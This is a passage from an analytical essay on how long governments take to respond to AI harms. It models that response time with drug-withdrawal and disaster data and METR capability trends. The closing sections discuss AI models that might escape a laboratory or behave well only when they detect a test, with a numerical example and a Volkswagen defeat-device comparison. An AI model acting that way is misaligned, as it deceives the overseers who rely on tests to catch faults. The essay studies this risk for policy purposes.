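*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) suggests ways to measure these delays. The article is about robots and their effects on work, but the measures suit other kinds of AI. Observational lag is the time until an effect becomes reliably visible. Liu proposes tracking it by how often and how late companies report, and what share of uses their reports cover. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as an enforceable duty, a formal review or a funded programme. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count as responses. Distributive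 lag is the time before help reaches the people affected.

By this standard, the White House accord has not ended the institutional lag for the test incidents, and it will do so only if it leads to something enforceable. For deepfakes, the observational lag was short because the press described them within weeks, and nearly all the delay was institutional. This is a reason to doubt that better incident reporting would have brought the Take It Down Act much sooner.

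The share of cases covered is probably the most useful of Liu's indicators, because a government can react quickly to every case it knows about and still miss most of the harm. American regulators hear about serious crashes of automated cars within days, but have no comparable count of people harmed by chatbots. One example of distributive lag is the girl in Texas who waited nine months for Snapchat to remove her picture. The law now allows 48 hours. The FTC collects complaints about platforms that miss the deadline, but to measure how long victims wait, it would also need data on the requests that nobody complained about.

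## What the historical delays predict for advanced AI

Suppose an AI system causes serious harm for the first time, and irreversible harm to a whole population will follow a year later unless somebody acts. The best starting estimate of the chance of acting in time is probably 38%, the share of 81 drugs linked to deaths that left the market in at least one country within a year of the first reported death. I chose this figure because the sample is fairly large and starts with deaths, but drugs are a poor fit for AI, and estimates from other past cases range from 0 to 100%.

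### Which past cases resemble AI

The table shows the results of the same test for four groups of cases. For drugs, the count starts at the first reported death; for disasters, on the day they happened; and for the rest, at the first serious harm.

| Past cases | What counts as acting | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 drugs linked to deaths | First withdrawal in any country | 31 (38%) | 43 (53%) |
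| Asbestos, leaded petrol and PCBs | Harm measurably falls | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Seven disasters that led to quick laws | First new law or treaty | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Deepfakes, chatbots and self-driving test cars | First company fix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same three AI harms | First binding rule | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Chatbots are like drugs in that many people use them, serious harm is rare, and the first evidence is usually a report about one person. Regulators have often acted on such case reports, which provided the evidence for 83% of the drug withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied. Unlike drugs, however, AI models change from one year to the next, and most governments let companies release them without approval.

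Industrial chemicals are a better comparison if whole industries come to depend on AI and its makers hold most of the evidence, or if its harms are hard to trace. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar distinction in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Investigators can usually tell whether a vehicle failed after a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms do. One difference from asbestos is that AI companies often have records of what their products did, so the evidence should not take 40 years to arrive.

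Anyone who expects AI to cause one large, visible accident would naturally compare it to the disasters. These cases make governments look fast, partly because I picked ones where a law followed and started counting late. For example, steamboat boilers killed people for 36 years before a law clearly reduced the explosions.

The AI cases involve the same companies and legislatures that would have to respond next time. However, there are only three cases, nobody has shown that any of the new rules reduced the harms, and those harms were small compared with the ones people fear most.

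The definition of success matters as much as the choice of cases. Leaded petrol would count as a quick success by the standard used for the drugs, because New York banned it soon after the deaths of 1924. But measurements did not show lead levels in Americans' blood starting to fall until about fifty years later.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject using historical delays to make predictions about advanced AI. They write that AI risk has no useful reference class and no precise model, so estimates of it are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They think research can settle some of these questions, as it did for the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

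The spread of results in the table supports their objection. But a government that waits for harm is relying on a short delay, even if no one estimates its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a reference class when they assume that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier technologies did. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, calls part of this reasoning a non sequitur because AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike anything before it.

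### A worked estimate

Reactive learning prevents an irreversible harm only if the response lag is shorter than the window. Before that race can even start, a smaller harm has to happen and people have to recognise it. So the chance that waiting works is

chance of acting in time = w × r × a

where w is the chance that a recoverable warning comes before the irreversible harm, r is the chance that people recognise the warning if it comes, and a is the chance that they then act before the window closes. The estimate assumes that an irreversible harm is on its way, and does not address how likely that is.

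The drug sample puts *a* at 38% with a one-year window and 53% with a two-year window. Because the sample is small, chance alone could easily have shifted the 38% figure to anywhere from about 28% to 49%.

Both figures are generous, mainly because the sample includes only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. If one equally dangerous drug were still on sale for every withdrawn drug, the 38% would fall to 19%.

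A withdrawal in a single country also counts as success. Britain withdrew the diabetes drug troglitazone because of fatal liver damage, while the United States at first only changed the label to require more monitoring. The British withdrawal protected British patients, but a national ban would do much less against an AI system that can act over the internet from another country. Only 26 of the 95 drugs in the full study (27%) reportedly left the market worldwide. If that share also holds for the quick withdrawals, about 10% of the drugs left one market within a year and eventually left all of them.

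Finally, drug regulators already existed and had the power to take a product off the market, but legislators might have to create that power for AI after the first harm.

There are also reasons to think 38% is too low. One patient's death is weak evidence against a drug that helps many others, whereas a large AI accident would be much harder to ignore. A company can also withdraw a model within days if it runs on the company's own computers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. I still guess 38% is too high for a harm that crosses borders, because action by one company or country would not be enough.

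Nobody has good data for w or r, so the values in the next table are invented.

| Warning comes first (w) | People recognise it (r) | In time, one-year window | In time, two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 38% | 53% |
| 90% | 90% | 31% | 43% |
| 70% | 70% | 19% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 50% | 4% | 5% |

Recognition needs its own factor because the drug figures count from a death that someone had already reported and linked to the drug. Recognition here means only that people publicly connect the harm to AI. The lag already includes the time it takes to agree on the cause and choose a response.

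In the row where w and r are both 50%, doubling the window from one year to two raises the chance of success from 10% to 13%. Keeping the one-year window but using better monitoring to raise r to 90% would bring the chance to 17%. Even a government that always acted within a year of recognising a warning would succeed only 25% of the time, because in the other cases the warning never comes or nobody recognises it.

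A much longer window would make waiting more reasonable. Of the 462 drugs withdrawn for side effects of all kinds, about three-quarters had left at least one market within 15 years of the first report. For drugs launched after 1960, the same share had done so within about eight years.

### How far AI moves during a typical delay

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a report for the evaluation group METR, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The report finds that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The table converts some of the historical delays into doublings at that rate.

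| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl to two treaties | 5 months | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| One-year window in the estimate | 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| First deepfake reports to Virginia's law | 19 months | 5.3 | 39 times |
| First chatbot-linked suicide to New York's law | 32 months | 8.9 | 470 times |
| Median drug, first report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 20 | 1 million times |

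The trend will probably change or stop being meaningful long before it reaches the last row, so that row should not be read as a forecast. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and a million times that is about 14,000 years of full-time work, which nobody could test.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would change the 20 doublings to 18 or 22. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

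Doublings in task length are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

More importantly, task length does not measure harm, which depends on who uses a system, what it can access, what it is trying to do and which safeguards are in place. The chatbots linked to suicides and the apps that make fake nudes did not need any skill at long software projects. A model that can work alone for a week may do no damage if it has no access to anything important.

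Time horizons also leave out some abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The doublings show how different the technology may be by the time a rule arrives. When New York's chatbot law took effect, people were no longer using the models of early 2023. A law that requires a result, such as a proper response to suicidal users, can remain applicable through such changes better than one that describes a particular kind of software.

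There is no evidence that harm grows in proportion to task length, but assuming it does gives some idea of how large a safety margin the estimate relies on. A one-year window would then mean that harm becomes irreversible at only ten times the level at which people can recognise it. A hundredfold gap would give two years.

The pace may also be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If harm kept pace with capabilities, a further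 doubling of speed would halve every window.

### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks come from using it, so they consider the speed of AI research the wrong thing to watch. They also think organisations take decades to change how they work. Electric power had little effect on productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers to benefit from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

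Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous uses to spread most slowly. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Part of the problem was that it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to work well in less important tasks before anyone trusts it with more important ones, so its faults should come to light while they are still fairly easy to fix.

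If they are right, the window could be decades long, and even a slow government would often act in time. But some harms can occur before organizations adopt AI. Talking to a chatbot about suicide is a very serious use of AI, and it could spread without hospitals or employers adopting anything. The break-ins of 2026 happened during companies' own tests, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented them.

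Criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accept this and say their case on misuse depends on whether new abilities help attackers or defenders more. They point to the early internet, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their software automatically and paying people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

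This is a good example of learning from harm, but the damage was mostly recoverable, and defenders had years to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan want the same approach for AI, including better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find their own weaknesses. In a 2025 guide to their position, they write that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) also argues for resilience, because damaging AI incidents may become a permanent part of life.

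Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strict limits on access to powerful models, partly because such limits would gain a few months at most before similar models became widely available. Based on the drug figures, adding three months to a one-year window would raise the chance of acting in time from 38% to perhaps 42%, a small gain unless defenders have a plan for using those months. But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that American policy on resilience has so far been underwhelming. Their approach needs governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, which the record of workplace safety rules suggests will be difficult.

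### Whether people would understand a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of more capable AI, doubt that a warning event would help much by itself. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI with the Apollo programme. A fire in 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Engineers traced it to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later Moon-landing missions succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies cannot trace a model's bad behaviour to a specific fault like that wire, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

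The Comet airliner supports the argument that safeguards depend on understanding the cause of a failure, since the changes engineers made before they knew the cause did not prevent a second crash. But steamboats show that some safeguards work without a full explanation, because explosions became much rarer while engineers were still arguing about why boilers burst. After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic retrained its models and also ran experiments to find the cause, though part of its explanation is still only a suspicion.

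Yudkowsky and Soares also expect early warnings to look unimpressive. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence might try to escape in a laboratory, fail, and seem slightly ridiculous, rather than destroy a tenth of the planet. People then get used to such stories and no longer treat a more competent attempt as news.

A disaster could lead people to the wrong conclusion. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might argue that they urgently needed better AI to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Covid-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began in a laboratory. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, partly because some officials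 had already wanted to.

The response to a disaster fairly often doesn't match the problem, as with the American drug law that followed thalidomide. This makes it hard to predict whether a warning about AI would lead to useful safeguards, useless ones or none.

Other writers on AI governance are more hopeful about warning events, but only if policies and a shared understanding of the danger exist beforehand. The history of quick laws supports the need for policies prepared in advance, because the responses to all seven disasters in the table built on earlier work.

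A shared understanding matters because the cause of an event is not obvious from the event itself. If an AI system running intensive care machines in many hospitals quietly caused patients to die, one hospital might blame a power cut, another a bad software update and a third its own staff. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. An AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to trace, since investigators would have to identify both where the virus came from and how much AI had helped.

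People also tend to remember disruption more than danger. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers for a few hours, which worried security experts but made little lasting impression on other people. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of an American fuel pipeline company. They did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and the resulting shortages and panic buying prompted a White House response. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that a worsening information environment may make people less able to recognize warnings.

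One risk of planning ahead is that the people most likely to do it already fear AI and may treat every incident as proof that they were right. It would help if they and their critics said beforehand which events would change their minds and what policy should follow. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes that the American government convene AI companies and security officials every week to review incidents and near misses. The group might recognise a pattern earlier, though it would depend on companies being honest about their own failures.

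The worked estimate gives a rough idea of how much preparation could help. With w and r at 50% and a one-year window, the chance of success is 10%. Having policies ready might make governments act as quickly as they did after the seven disasters, when five of the seven responses came within a year. That would raise the chance to 18%. If preparation also raised recognition to 90%, the chance would reach 32%. This is probably close to the most that preparation could achieve, because the seven disasters were chosen for their quick responses and some of the resulting laws worked badly.

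### Whether AI could shorten the lag

AI can already make harms easier to notice. Anthropic's automated search for break-ins covered far more test records than people could have read. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Google, which added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. Similar systems could search hospital records or reports of side effects for unusual patterns.

Instant detection would help most with harms that took a long time to notice. On one reading of the Swedish metamizole case, the harm went unnoticed for 21 of the 22 years between the first recorded death and the drug's withdrawal, so instant detection would have cut the lag to one year. For steamboats, it would have cut the lag from 36 years to 16. It would have done little for American workplace rules, which took years to finish even after the agency had started work on them.

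Most of the delay in responding to deepfakes came after they were widely known. AI could draft a rule or analyse public comments in an afternoon, but it could not make employers and unions agree, and people will probably still want hearings and the right to sue.

AI may also shorten the window. Suppose the window closes two and a half years after the first serious harm, and people take one year to notice the harm and another to decide on a safeguard that works at once. The safeguard arrives six months early. If AI halves both the window and the time to notice, but deciding still takes a year, the safeguard arrives after 18 months and the window closes after 15. The safeguard is then three months late, even though people responded faster.

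### Faults that stay hidden during tests

All of this assumes that a dangerous system causes visible harm before it causes irreversible harm. A system might instead behave well whenever it seems to be under test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that better AI will also be better at detecting deception. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligent system would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system.

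Hidden faults would also make a good safety record less reassuring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that a test exposes 90% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance of a fault falls to about 2%. But if half of all faulty models can recognise the test and behave well during it, the test exposes only 45% of faults, and the chance of a fault after a pass is about 12%. If all faulty models can do this, the chance stays at 20% after a pass.

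A harm can also stay out of sight without any deception, as the earliest of Anthropic's break-ins did for about seven months.

Unlike asbestos, some later products could behave differently during an inspection. In 2008, Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The deception became public in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software deliberately and knew what it did, but if an AI model learned to behave differently during tests, nobody at the company that developed it might know.
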